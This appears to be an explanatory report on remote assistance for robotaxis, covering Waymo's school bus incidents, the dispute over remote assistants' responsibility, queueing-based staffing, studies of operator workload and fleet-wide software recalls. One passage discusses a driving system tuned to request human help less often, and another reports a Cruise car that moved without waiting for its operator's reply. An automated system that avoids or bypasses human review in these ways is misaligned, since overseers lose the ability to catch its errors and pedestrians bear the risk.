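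Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026) that the incidents in Austin caused no collisions and that Waymo's cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do. The other five vehicles that passed the bus that morning were ordinary passenger cars, and four of them passed it before the Waymo did. One street provides too little evidence to establish how often either group passes school buses this way. But the ADS had stopped correctly, and it drove on only after a human told it the signals were off.

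The incident came after a software change that was supposed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that change was adequate, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

### Does the assistant share in the driving?

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's assistants respond to specific requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and the ADS can use or reject what they tell it. Miller compares this to phoning a friend on a quiz show, where the contestant hears the friend's opinion but remains responsible for the answer. He adds that taxi drivers also radio their dispatchers when they are unsure, and nobody concludes that they cannot drive. A car that never asked for help would either block the road or carry on with too much confidence.

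Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, responds with a thought experiment. A shuttle follows a line in the road, so its driver only has to stop and go at traffic lights. The company moves her to a distant office and gives her a video feed and the same two pedals. It then replaces the pedals with a "stop" button and a "go" button. Later, software handles most of the lights, and the office connects her only when the software cannot tell red from green. If she presses "go" at a red light, the shuttle still enters the junction. Finally, the company changes only her job title, to "remote assistant". Koopman finds no step at which the driver stops being responsible for what happens when she presses "go".

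The new job title does not change what she is responsible for, but the earlier step of connecting her only on request does. She can then no longer notice a danger that the software has missed, so she cannot be responsible for missing it. The example also favours Koopman's conclusion because traffic lights are the only driving task in it. A real ADS that receives a wrong answer about a light can still brake for a pedestrian.

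At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo described the assistant's information as "just one additional input" to the ADS. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replies that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also just one of many inputs to a computer. He suggests that a Waymo car might properly count as Level 2 while it is asking for help. That classification fits the Austin case badly, because at Level 2 a person watches the road and must step in when the automation makes a mistake. The assistant in Michigan was there to answer a question and, by Waymo's account of the job, could not brake the car.

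Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* distinguishes a supervisor, who must notice trouble unprompted, from a "decider", who only answers when the system asks. The decider is responsible for that answer and must take due care over it. Koopman argues that the decider has a part in the outcome if the answer can change what the vehicle does, and that asking is pointless otherwise.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Waymo's claim is mainly about who controls the pedals, and on this point Waymo is right. In Austin, the ADS stopped the car, held it there and pulled away. The assistant supplied a fact about the surroundings, which would count as assistance under both SAE International's definitions and the test by Shi and colleagues.

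Koopman's claim is about who has authority over a decision. The dynamic driving task includes watching the road, and Koopman counts working out the state of a traffic signal as part of it. In Austin, the ADS passed that part of the task to a person. The car stood still until she answered, then drove off. The NTSB has not established what the car would have done if she had said "Yes", but asking her would have had little purpose if the car was going to drive on regardless.

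Waymo's main safeguard against bad advice from remote assistants is that the ADS can reject it. The protection varies with the kind of reply, because an ADS can check only some replies against its sensor data and must largely accept the rest.

| Reply from the assistant | What the ADS can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A path around an obstacle | Whether anything is on the path or about to cross it | Whether the situation justifies breaking a traffic rule |
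| A lane to use | Whether the visible part of the lane is clear | Whether the lane is open to traffic |
| Approval of the vehicle's own plan | Whether the way is still clear | Whether the doubt behind the request was unfounded |
| The meaning of an object or signal | Its own reading, which it may not be sure of | The answer itself |

The Austin question belongs in the bottom row. The Waymo's lane past the bus was apparently clear, so an obstacle check would not have kept the car stopped. Drivers have to wait at a school bus because a child may still step out, and no sensor can detect a child hidden behind the bus. The ADS could have rejected the "No" only by relying on its own reading of the signals, and it had presumably sent the question because that reading was uncertain.

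When the ADS has already stopped for what looks like a school bus, its designers could require a second person to confirm a remote assistant's "No" before the vehicle moves. A "Yes" would not need confirming, because waiting behind a bus unnecessarily takes a minute at most, while wrongly passing one can kill a child.

Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes another incident, in January 2024, when a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco entered a junction on red after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, apparently while reacting to the car, but nobody reported an injury. The two incidents show that the safeguard can fail when the question is about a signal, but only the companies have the data to work out how often it does.

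Koopman sometimes goes further than the evidence. In an update to his essay, he writes that, according to the NTSB, "a remote driver" contributed to the school bus incident. The NTSB calls her a remote assistance agent and has not yet assigned a cause. The word "driver" also suggests that she could have stopped the car after noticing her mistake, which nothing in the NTSB's account indicates. The Austin case supports his narrower claim much better, because her answer settled the one question on which the children's safety depended, so calling it advice understates its effect.

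In the essay about the red light, Koopman prefers to hold the manufacturer accountable when its ADS accepts bad advice from a remote assistant. He warns that holding assistants accountable instead would make them scapegoats for a system they did not design.

### After the collision in Santa Monica

Eleven days after the Austin incident, an assistant had to deal with a car that had just hit a child. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 8:30 in the morning on 23 January, an empty Waymo was driving at 17 mph past a queue of cars near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in the queue and ran between two vehicles into the road. The Waymo braked, but the front right of the car hit her. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

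According to the NTSB, no assistant was involved until after the impact. The car stopped in its lane almost at once. An assistant in Novi then called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb further up the street, where it stayed until the police came.

When a remote assistant tells a vehicle to move and where to go, the automated driving system (ADS) still does the driving. After a collision, the decision to move can injure someone a second time. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and then began to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). It had sent an alert to Cruise's office but did not wait for a reply. Koopman suggests that if it had waited, and an operator had approved the manoeuvre without noticing her, few people would call that operator blameless.

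In Santa Monica the girl had already walked away from the car, so the risk was much smaller. In other collisions the assistant may have to use the pictures to check whether anyone is under the vehicle, which the ADS may be unable to do. Koopman notes that some vehicles have poor sensing beneath them and that a crash can damage the sensors. Waymo told Markey that its ADS should pull over after a collision whether or not a person confirms the collision. That gets the car out of traffic sooner, but it leaves the ADS to determine whether moving is safe. Education Week reports that NHTSA is investigating the Santa Monica collision, including what Waymo did after the impact.

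### How companies train their assistants

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), which is connected with SAE International, has published two sets of voluntary guidance on this work. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) mainly defines the job. It describes how the vehicle collects data, what may trigger a request and how the assistant responds, and offers suggestions for training. In one of its examples, reported by AutoVision News, temporary lines at roadworks lead onto the hard shoulder, and the ADS asks for confirmation before driving there.

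One sentence in the 2023 guidance became central to the dispute. Koopman quotes it as stating that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions" such as the dynamic driving task. When the guidance was new, he called it "useful and timely" in AutoVision News and explained that it leaves the vehicle fully responsible for safety. By April 2026, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, he strongly disagreed with any reading of the guidance that gives assistants no role in safety.

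In August 2026 the consortium added guidance on the assistants themselves. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) covers how companies should train, qualify and assess assistants, and the human factors that affect their performance. It is also meant to give companies a standard way to explain their programmes to the public.

The letters to Markey show that practice varies widely. Motional's training takes about 60 days and includes classroom lessons, practice on a closed course and supervised work. May Mobility's trainees begin with simulations, then assist real vehicles on private roads and finally on public ones. Waymo's trainees practise on recordings of real events. They must pass a test for each type of request, and must pass again every six months. Working hours differ even more. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night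 shifts. May Mobility's shifts last seven and three-quarter hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work.

Waymo measures its assistants on accuracy and speed. The two goals can conflict, since a second look at a school bus takes time. Koopman imagines a tired assistant who presses "proceed" because a timer is running down and she will be reprimanded if she is slow. Nothing published so far suggests that haste caused the mistake in Austin. According to Waymo's letter, an assistant who makes a mistake loses her certificate at once and must retrain before returning, which offers some protection against careless work.

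In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme against the 2023 guidance. Its auditors spent several days at an assistance centre and also examined whether the work was remote assistance or remote driving. Waymo reports that the auditors confirmed its policies and practices followed the guidance. The wrong answer in Austin came in January 2026. Waymo samples its assistants' answers for quality, but it does not disclose in its letter what share are wrong.

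## How many vehicles can one person oversee?

The number depends mainly on whether the person waits for requests or watches the vehicles constantly. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, or one person for every 43 cars. In October 2026 Shanghai set a default of one remote safety officer per vehicle for tests and demonstrations with no safety officer on board, though companies can apply to have one officer oversee three vehicles.

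### Answering requests and watching vehicles

Other Chinese rules use similar ratios. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, reports that Jiangmen has required at least one remote officer for every three vehicles since September 2026. The one-to-three limit goes back at least to a national guide that the Ministry of Transport issued in December 2023. For taxis, the ministry allowed remote officers only for fully automated vehicles, in designated areas and with the city government's consent.

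The China Academy of Transportation Sciences (2025) says in its drafting notes to *Operating Rules for Remote Safety Officers* that while a robotaxi is running normally, the officer would watch it and any changes around it. If something goes wrong, the officer would report it and, depending on how serious it is, take over the driving, have the taxi pull over or work with staff on the street. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, in its draft *Implementing Measures for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Testing and Demonstration*, also expected remote officers to monitor vehicles and take control promptly in an emergency.

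Waymo's assistants only answer requests, so the company rejects a comparison with airline dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish.

Shanghai's ratio limits how many vehicles one person can oversee at once. Waymo's ratio depends on how often its cars send requests and how long staff take to answer them. If each car sent half as many requests, the same staff could cover twice as many cars with the same workload.

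The two figures also count different things. Waymo's 70 include the Event Response Team, so fewer than 70 people answer routine requests. The 70 are also only the people on duty, and filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees. The ratio may have changed since February. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas without disclosing its exact fleet sizes.

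Waymo's figures put an upper limit on how much help its cars receive. With 70 people on duty at all times, staff work 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet provides over 400,000 rides in that time. Even if staff never paused between requests, each ride would receive at most 106 seconds of their time on average. By comparison, a 20-minute ride under Shanghai's default ratio takes 20 minutes of an officer's time.

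### How many people a queue of requests needs

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the number of agents needed to answer requests. The average number of busy agents is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the average time each request takes, in hours. Dividing this by the number of agents on duty gives their utilisation, the share of their time spent on requests.

Companies do not publish their request rates or their average handling times in seconds, so the figures in this example are assumptions. Suppose that 3,000 cars each send one request an hour and that each answer takes 30 seconds. That makes 90,000 seconds of work per hour, which keeps 25 agents busy on average. Seventy agents could answer 8,400 requests an hour, almost three times as many as arrive.

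Twenty-five agents would not be enough, because requests arrive unevenly. Whenever a few more than usual come in, a queue forms, and the agents have no spare time to clear it. The table uses the Erlang C formula, developed for telephone exchanges, which assumes that requests arrive independently and that handling times vary randomly around 30 seconds.

| Agents on duty | Utilisation | Requests that have to wait | Average wait, all requests |
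|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 96% | 78% | 23 seconds |
| 30 | 83% | 25% | 1.5 seconds |
| 35 | 71% | 4% | 0.1 seconds |
| 43 | 58% | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Practically none |
| 70 | 36% | Practically none | Practically none |

A centre that wants to answer quickly must pay agents to be idle for much of their shift. With 43 agents, each is idle more than 40% of the time. Cutting the staff to 30 would save almost a third of the wages, but a quarter of the cars would have to wait.

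Handling time matters as much as the number of requests. If answers took a minute instead of 30 seconds, the same 3,000 requests would keep 50 agents busy, and 70 agents could answer only 4,200 an hour.

### When many cars need help at once

The formula works well when cars run into problems independently. But cars in the same city share traffic lights, weather, roadworks and mobile networks, and they all run the same software, so one event can make hundreds of them request help within minutes.

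If the 3,000 requests per hour arrive in six bursts of 500, the average workload is still 25 agents and the utilisation of 70 agents is still 36%, as in the table's last row, where practically no car waits. But the 70 agents now need seven rounds of 30 seconds to answer the first 490 requests in each burst, so the last ten cars wait three and a half minutes before anyone looks at their requests.

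A longer disruption is worse. If traffic lights failed across a city, as they did in San Francisco's blackout of December 2025, and 829 of the cars each sent a request every two minutes, they would send 24,870 requests an hour, enough to keep 207 agents busy. Seventy agents could answer 8,400 an hour, so the backlog would grow by about 275 requests a minute for as long as requests arrived at this rate.

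In practice, a car might not send another request while it is stopped waiting for an answer, which would limit the backlog to 829. Even then, if each car sends its next request two minutes after the last answer, and all 70 agents work on nothing else, each car would repeatedly drive for two minutes and then stand still for almost four.

A daily average would hide all this. If the lights fail for one hour and the fleet sends its usual 3,000 requests in each of the other 23, the average is about 4,000 requests an hour, less than half of what 70 agents can handle.

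Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, worked out the mathematics of requests that arrive in large batches. In their model, a batch forms when a car approaches something it may not be able to handle. A computer simulates many ways the situation could develop and sends each one to a different person, so that the car has an answer ready for whichever one happens. They note that bursts of arrivals and cars travelling in close formation could also produce batches.

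Daw and colleagues applied the model to robotaxis that each drive 70,000 miles a year and need help once every 5,205 miles, with each task taking one minute. A fleet of 1,000 would then need help about one and a half times an hour, averaged over the year. If each occasion produced 500 tasks, only about 13 people would be busy on average, but starting all 500 tasks at once would require 500 free people. They sized the staff so that the tasks would exceed its capacity at most 0.1% of the time. Even with batches of 500, a fleet of 1,000 taxis needed no more than one remote operator per taxi, and larger fleets needed fewer per taxi. They conclude that staffing remote centres takes substantially fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car.

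That conclusion probably still holds, but the 5,205-mile figure used to reach it is a poor guide to staffing today. It comes from reports that the robotaxi company Cruise filed in California for 2018, when companies counted "disengagements", the moments when a test car needed its human driver. Waymo's rate that year was one disengagement per 11,154 miles. Its fleet now drives over four million miles a week, which at that rate would produce about two requests an hour. Hardly any company would keep 70 people on duty for that, so requests for remote assistance are almost certainly much more common than disengagements were.

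Koopman argues that companies must be able to add remote staff quickly when a power cut or an earthquake affects many cars, because dozens or hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block the emergency services. He adds that the more cautious the cars are about driving on without help, the more requests the staff must be able to handle at once.

### What several vehicles do to one person's attention

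Handling time, which the queue model treats as fixed, depends on how fast a person can understand a street she has not been watching. Koopman thinks ten seconds may be enough for a driver who is ready to take over on an empty, straight road. For a chaotic situation, he suggests 45 seconds or a minute, and possibly longer for someone who relies on poor video at night. These are an engineer's estimates, not measurements. If they are roughly right, a citywide emergency increases both the number of requests and the time each one takes.

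*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser et al., 2025) measured how people cope with several requests at once. Twenty-three volunteers guided simulated cars through motorway roadworks from a single screen. One to four cars requested help at once, and the volunteers had two minutes to get them all through. They could open two requests at a time but guide only one car at a time. The study compared three ways of giving guidance: drawing a path with the mouse, placing points for the car to follow, and choosing from paths the software suggested.

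After each trial the volunteers rated their workload on a 20-point scale covering mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. The average rating rose from 5.5 with one request to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. As the number of requests grew, cars waited longer for attention and volunteers left more requests unresolved. Volunteers also guided the cars along paths that strayed further from the middle of the lane when there were two or more requests than when there was one. The software could present seven requests at once, but the researchers stopped at four because pilot tests had shown that four were already very demanding.

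How volunteers guided the cars made almost as much difference as how many they oversaw. They rated their workload at 9.7 on average when they drew paths and at 6.1 when they chose from suggestions. They left far more requests unresolved when drawing, especially with four cars. A company can therefore assign more cars to each person by having the automated driving system (ADS) propose a plan, as Motional's does. But a person who only has to click on a suggestion may approve a bad one more readily, which Colley and colleagues did not test.

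Eye tracking showed that when several cars needed help, the volunteers directed more than a quarter of their gaze at the panel with the second open request, although they could not guide that car. They hardly looked at the list of waiting requests, so someone busy with one car is unlikely to notice that a more urgent request has arrived. One volunteer proposed that the main view should switch to the most urgent case after a short warning.

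The experiment shows that performance declines between one and four simultaneous requests, but it does not establish a safe number. The volunteers were between 18 and 28 years old and had no experience of the work, so trained staff might do better. On the other hand, the simulation had no network delay, the volunteers worked for only about 80 minutes, and mistakes had no consequences. The results also do not give a ratio of staff to vehicles, because one person could cover 40 cars that rarely send requests without ever facing four at once.

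People who watch several vehicles continuously must divide their attention even when nothing is wrong. Suppose an officer in Shanghai looks at three cars in turn for five seconds each. Each car then goes unwatched for ten seconds at a time, long enough to travel 134 metres at 30 mph. Assigning one person to each car avoids this gap, but people still find it hard to stay alert when almost nothing happens.

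If the officer takes control of one car, nobody is watching the other two. Hashimoto and colleagues, cited by Colley and colleagues, studied how many extra operators a centre needs at that moment, which could be as many as one for each remaining car. The risk that two or more cars need her at once grows faster than the number of cars. Suppose each car needs an officer's full attention 1% of the time, independently of the others. With three cars, these needs would overlap for about one second in every hour, rising to about 15 seconds with ten cars. After a power cut they would overlap far more often, because they would no longer be independent.

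The idea of one person overseeing ten vehicles has moved beyond the laboratory. Colley and colleagues describe a project called HAVOC in which 15 people each monitored ten automated lorries and had to help in five events. In two of them, they drove a lorry with a steering wheel and pedals. The participants couldn't see all round the lorry and were unsure when the automation could take over again. Both problems lengthen the time a person spends on one vehicle while the other nine are unsupervised.

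Colley and colleagues also cite Cummings and colleagues, who consider it unsafe to expect a remote operator to take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds. That limits takeovers to vehicles moving at less than 10 mph or already stopped at the roadside. The more vehicles one person oversees, the more each vehicle's safety depends on its ability to stop without the operator. *What is worse than a back seat driver*, a review of research on remote operation, similarly describes a widening gap between what companies want from remote operators and what people can appropriately do. It recommends constraining or avoiding some of these roles.

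### Software that ranks vehicles by urgency

Software can help with part of this problem by telling staff which vehicle to look at first. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model on a central server checks the plans of many vehicles. Each vehicle sends a short message with the nearby lane markings, the road users it has detected, their predicted movements and its own planned path. The model describes the scene, assesses the plan and gives it an urgency score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10 means immediate danger.

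The message contains no pictures, so it takes up about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for images from all the cameras. Its written description is meant to help an operator understand the scene quickly when she switches to an unfamiliar vehicle.

To test FleetAgent, Peng and colleagues took recordings of human driving and replaced some of the drivers' paths with unsuitable ones, such as accelerating towards the car in front instead of keeping a steady speed. Another language model drafted a description and a score for each plan, and people corrected them. The researchers counted a failure whenever FleetAgent's score was lower than the corrected score or more than two points higher. FleetAgent failed in 12.1% of cases. The general-purpose model they built it on failed in 15.1% when given the same information as text, and the best of the other general-purpose models they tested failed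 in 13.6%.

FleetAgent therefore misjudged about one plan in eight. This failure rate counts both scores that are too low and scores that are much too high. A score that is too high wastes an operator's time, but one that is too low can leave a dangerous vehicle at the bottom of the list. Peng and colleagues consider the low scores worse but did not report them separately. They ran the test on recordings and have not yet studied whether the scores and descriptions help operators make better decisions.

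Answers took 4.4 seconds on average, and a car at 30 mph travels 59 metres in that time. This is too slow to prevent most collisions but fast enough to sort a queue. The queue formula also applies to the server, where scoring 3,000 cars once a minute would keep about 220 processors busy if each handled one car at a time. Peng and colleagues reduced the memory that each request needs so that a processor can handle many at once.

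Such a system could find cars whose ADS has made a bad plan but has not requested help, which a centre that only answers requests would miss. But if a car has not detected a pedestrian, she does not appear in its message, and a path through her looks safe. Ranking also doesn't reduce the amount of work. During the imagined power cut, the system could put a taxi that is blocking an ambulance first in the queue, but 70 agents would still have enough work for 207.

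### Why fewer requests can be a bad sign

The easiest way to cover more cars with the same staff is to have the cars request help less often. This is progress if the ADS has learned to handle more situations. But the staffing figures look the same if it has only become less likely to request help when it needs it, which is the danger Koopman warns about.

For example, suppose engineers train an ADS with a penalty of 100 points for a serious error and 1 point for a request for help. Requesting help is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 1%. If the company wants fewer requests and raises the penalty for them to 5 points, the threshold rises to 5%. A car that estimates a 3% chance that it has misread a set of cones would then no longer request help and would drive on instead.

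In 97 out of 100 such cases nothing goes wrong, and the company has shorter queues and lower costs. It also loses information, because every request produces a human answer that engineers can compare with the car's interpretation of the scene. When the car drives on without sending a request, nobody checks its interpretation unless something visibly goes wrong.

These penalties are invented, and Koopman is warning about the incentive, not about proven misconduct by a particular company. But he mentions two companies whose robotaxis drove into wet concrete after failing to interpret the markings around it.

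Unnecessary requests for help delay passengers, occupy staff and make the surge larger when something affects the whole city. A more useful measure than the number of requests is how often cars fail to send one when they should. A company could estimate this by having people review a random sample of moments when its cars did not send a request. If requests fall while the rate of missed requests stays low, the cars are probably improving, but if that rate rises, they are requesting help too rarely.

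A fixed ratio like Shanghai's weakens the incentive to suppress requests, because the company must pay for the same number of officers however few requests there are. Some incentive remains, because under the consultation draft a company could apply to have each officer oversee more vehicles based on its vehicles' actual performance, and a record with few interventions would presumably help its case.

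## How does a company control every car at once through software, maps and data?

A company can reduce its cars' need for remote staff by updating the software that controls how the cars drive, or by changing the maps and restrictions that determine where they may go.

### From a recording to a new release

A robotaxi's cameras, lidar and radar produce far more data than a mobile connection can carry, so the car stores most of it for a limited time and the company uploads only selected parts. Software on the car typically marks moments worth keeping, such as hard braking, a request for remote assistance or a pedestrian moving in a way the ADS had not predicted. The car sends short messages about its position and condition immediately, but it can send long recordings later, over a faster connection at the depot.

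A useful recording includes pictures, what the ADS detected, what it predicted other road users would do and which path it chose. From the pictures alone, engineers could not tell whether a car failed to detect a row of cones or detected them and drove through anyway, and the two faults need different corrections.

Most driving is uneventful and teaches the ADS little, so engineers look for rare scenes. Once they have one recording of a car misjudging a school bus, they can search for others like it. People or a large program in a data centre then label the scenes, for example by outlining the bus and marking its stop sign as folded or extended. A model that predicts movements can learn without labels, because the recording shows what each road user did next.

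Training adjusts the millions of numbers inside a model, called weights, so that its output matches the labels more closely. Engineers then run the new version on old recordings to see whether it handles them better. But if the new version brakes earlier than the real car did, the recorded driver behind may hit it, because the recording cannot change to show the driver slowing down. Simulations therefore need artificial road users that react.

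Simulation also lets engineers create many variations of a rare event. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, Waymo prepared for motorways by creating synthetic scenes and varying the robotaxi's behaviour, the actions of other road users and the surrounding conditions. Engineers can test a software version against thousands of these variations, but only in situations that someone thought to include.

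The company then runs road tests. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that when Waymo expands, it starts with trials on closed courses and then tests in phases on public roads. If managers approve a version for driverless use, the company updates the cars over the air, meaning through a wireless connection instead of at a workshop. Each car normally installs the update while parked and checks a digital signature to confirm that the file came from the company.

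In a staged release, only a few cars receive the new version at first. Staff compare these cars' hard braking, requests for help and traffic violations with those of the other cars. If the figures look normal, the company sends the version to more cars. If they get worse, it stops the release and can reinstall the old version.

### Maps, restrictions and recalls to the depot

A robotaxi's onboard map divides roads into short stretches of lane, each with information such as its speed limit and permitted directions. If a street is full of firefighters, staff need to close it. They mark its stretches as forbidden, and the ADS looks for a route that avoids those stretches. For a street with slow roadworks, staff can instead add a penalty to every route that uses it, so that a car takes the street only if the detour is long enough.

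Restrictions can depend on the time, the weather or the type of road. A company might keep its cars off motorways at night, or off low-lying fast roads during heavy rain. It can also lower the top speed for all cars without closing any roads. The cars help keep this information current. The first one to encounter a new row of cones can report it, and the company can then warn the others. Checking the report first delays the warning, but without a check, one mistaken detection could divert the whole fleet.

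The table shows who can use each method and how fast it works. The dates come from Waymo's filings with regulators, and the other entries describe the usual design.

| Method | How quickly does it act? | Who can trigger it? | Does the car need a live connection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software update | Days to weeks; an urgent Waymo update took 18 days from decision to last car | The company's safety managers | Only to download it |
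| Map or hazard update | Minutes to a day | Mapping staff, or a program that combines cars' reports | Only to receive it |
| Limit on areas, road types, speed or weather | Minutes to a day; Waymo imposed one within a day of a flood incident | Safety or operations staff, sometimes on a regulator's order | Only to receive it |
| Dispatch and routing | Seconds to minutes | The dispatch program or its staff | Yes, for each new trip or changed route |
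| Recall to the depot | Minutes to order, perhaps hours to complete | Operations or incident staff | To receive the order; the car then drives itself |
| Suspension of service | Minutes for new bookings, longer to clear the streets | Senior or incident staff | Not to stop bookings, but to redirect cars already out |

To suspend service, a company has to refuse new bookings, which it can do on its own servers, and separately get hundreds of cars off the streets. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that during the San Francisco power cut it suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or call them back to the depot. Requests for help had begun to rise well above normal almost an hour earlier.

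Waymo has since added an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. Staff can also mark an area as having a power outage, which gives every car there the reason for the dark lights and reduces the number of requests. Incident managers are on duty around the clock and can call on more than 100 specialists.

In this system, a regulator can restrict the fleet only by ordering the company to do so, and the company's staff then change the permissions. A school or city that lacks the power to give such an order can only ask the company to restrict the fleet.

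### The school bus recall

In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to notify the federal regulator of a defect.

The fault came from an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo had designed its ADS to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature had caused no known trouble at school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the ADS sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop sign out.

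Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it too early. This was the first event that Waymo later traced to the fault. Waymo found it through its own monitoring, and the police issued no citation. In October engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often, identified the cause and wrote a correction.

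On 30 October a group of managers called the Field Safety Committee decided to install the correction outside the normal release schedule. The first cars received it on 5 November and the last on 17 November, and none had to visit a workshop. With the new version, cars no longer prioritised clearing the way over staying still for a school bus. It also improved their behaviour near school buses in other ways.

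Waymo's Safety Board decided on the formal recall on 2 December, after every affected car had received the new software. Waymo owns all of the cars, so it had no other owners to notify. The delay was longer for another Waymo recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo submitted in May 2025, concerned software older than a release from the previous November. A recall of thousands of robotaxis therefore does not necessarily take them off the road.

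Waymo linked 12 police citations to the school bus fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. It reported no collisions. But School Bus Fleet describes an incident report from the Austin school district in which a Waymo car drove past a bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

#### Why a staged release could miss the fault

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the federal investigation that October, put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet drove about 14 million miles during the seven weeks in which the citations occurred, so the fault led to roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles.

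If Waymo had tried the August release on 5% of its cars for a week, those cars would have driven 100,000 miles, with about a 92% chance of receiving no citation. They would have had to drive 3.6 million miles, which would take 36 weeks, to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one.

Monitoring works better than waiting for the police because it also finds events that lead to no citation. Even if these events were ten times as common as citations, a one-week trial would have only slightly more than an even chance of including one. These calculations also assume that school bus encounters are spread evenly, but a trial during the August holidays might include hardly any. Simulating a car waiting behind a school bus would have been a much easier way to find the fault, if engineers had thought to check whether the new predictions affected that situation.

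#### What happened after the update

In a letter of 5 November, Waymo assured the Austin school district that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. The district counted five more violations after that date. According to NHTSA's copy of the filing, the rollout began on 5 November and took twelve days. This could partly explain the violations, because some cars in Austin may still have been running the old software.

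That cannot explain the incidents of 2026, such as the one on 12 January that followed a remote assistant's wrong answer. The NTSB is also investigating an incident two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370 reports that the agency added another from 25 March, in which children were boarding.

Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* concludes that the recall did not fully address the problem. That is correct if the problem is cars passing school buses. But the January case suggests that the August fault itself was fixed, because the car had stopped and was waiting for an answer. Waymo corrected one cause in every car, but the same violation can have several causes, and a central update removes only those that engineers have found.

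Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that Texas officials had counted at least 19 violations by December. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the fault. The counts may differ simply because some violations led to no citation, but some violations could also have had other causes.

As a faster remedy, the Austin district had also asked Waymo to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. Peña, its chief safety officer, said its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That comparison covers all driving, so it is weak evidence of how the cars behave at a stopped bus.

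School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin district recorded thousands of violations at its stopped buses that school year, and that officials attribute the vast majority to human drivers. A fair comparison with Waymo's cars would need the number of times each group encountered a stopped bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for every car, along with its procedures for grounding the fleet and restricting where it drives.

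### Restricting the fleet before correcting it

In April 2026, Waymo responded to a flood by restricting where and when its cars could drive, as Austin had wanted it to do for school buses. On 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water and slowed down, but still drove in. The same day, Waymo barred all 3,791 of its driverless cars from more of the places and conditions in which they might meet a flooded high-speed road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says Waymo did this through weather-related controls and changes to the map.

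The restriction took effect within a day because it did not depend on new driving software. It kept the cars away from roads where and when Waymo judged flooding likely, but did not improve how they responded to floodwater. Waymo was still developing the final correction when it submitted the recall in May, so a car that met an unexpected flood might still have slowed down without stopping.

Roadworks on motorways were harder to handle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) first describes six cases in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on one day, in which cars drove past slip road closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. Some failed to recognise the roadworks, gave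 more weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

Waymo restricted motorway driving again, and this time it also changed the software. Between 16 and 29 June it updated all 3,871 affected cars to recognise roadworks better, give them more weight and slow down when they might be driving through them. It also improved its advance information about planned roadworks and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a roadworks area. Motorway driving resumed from 25 June, starting in Phoenix, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

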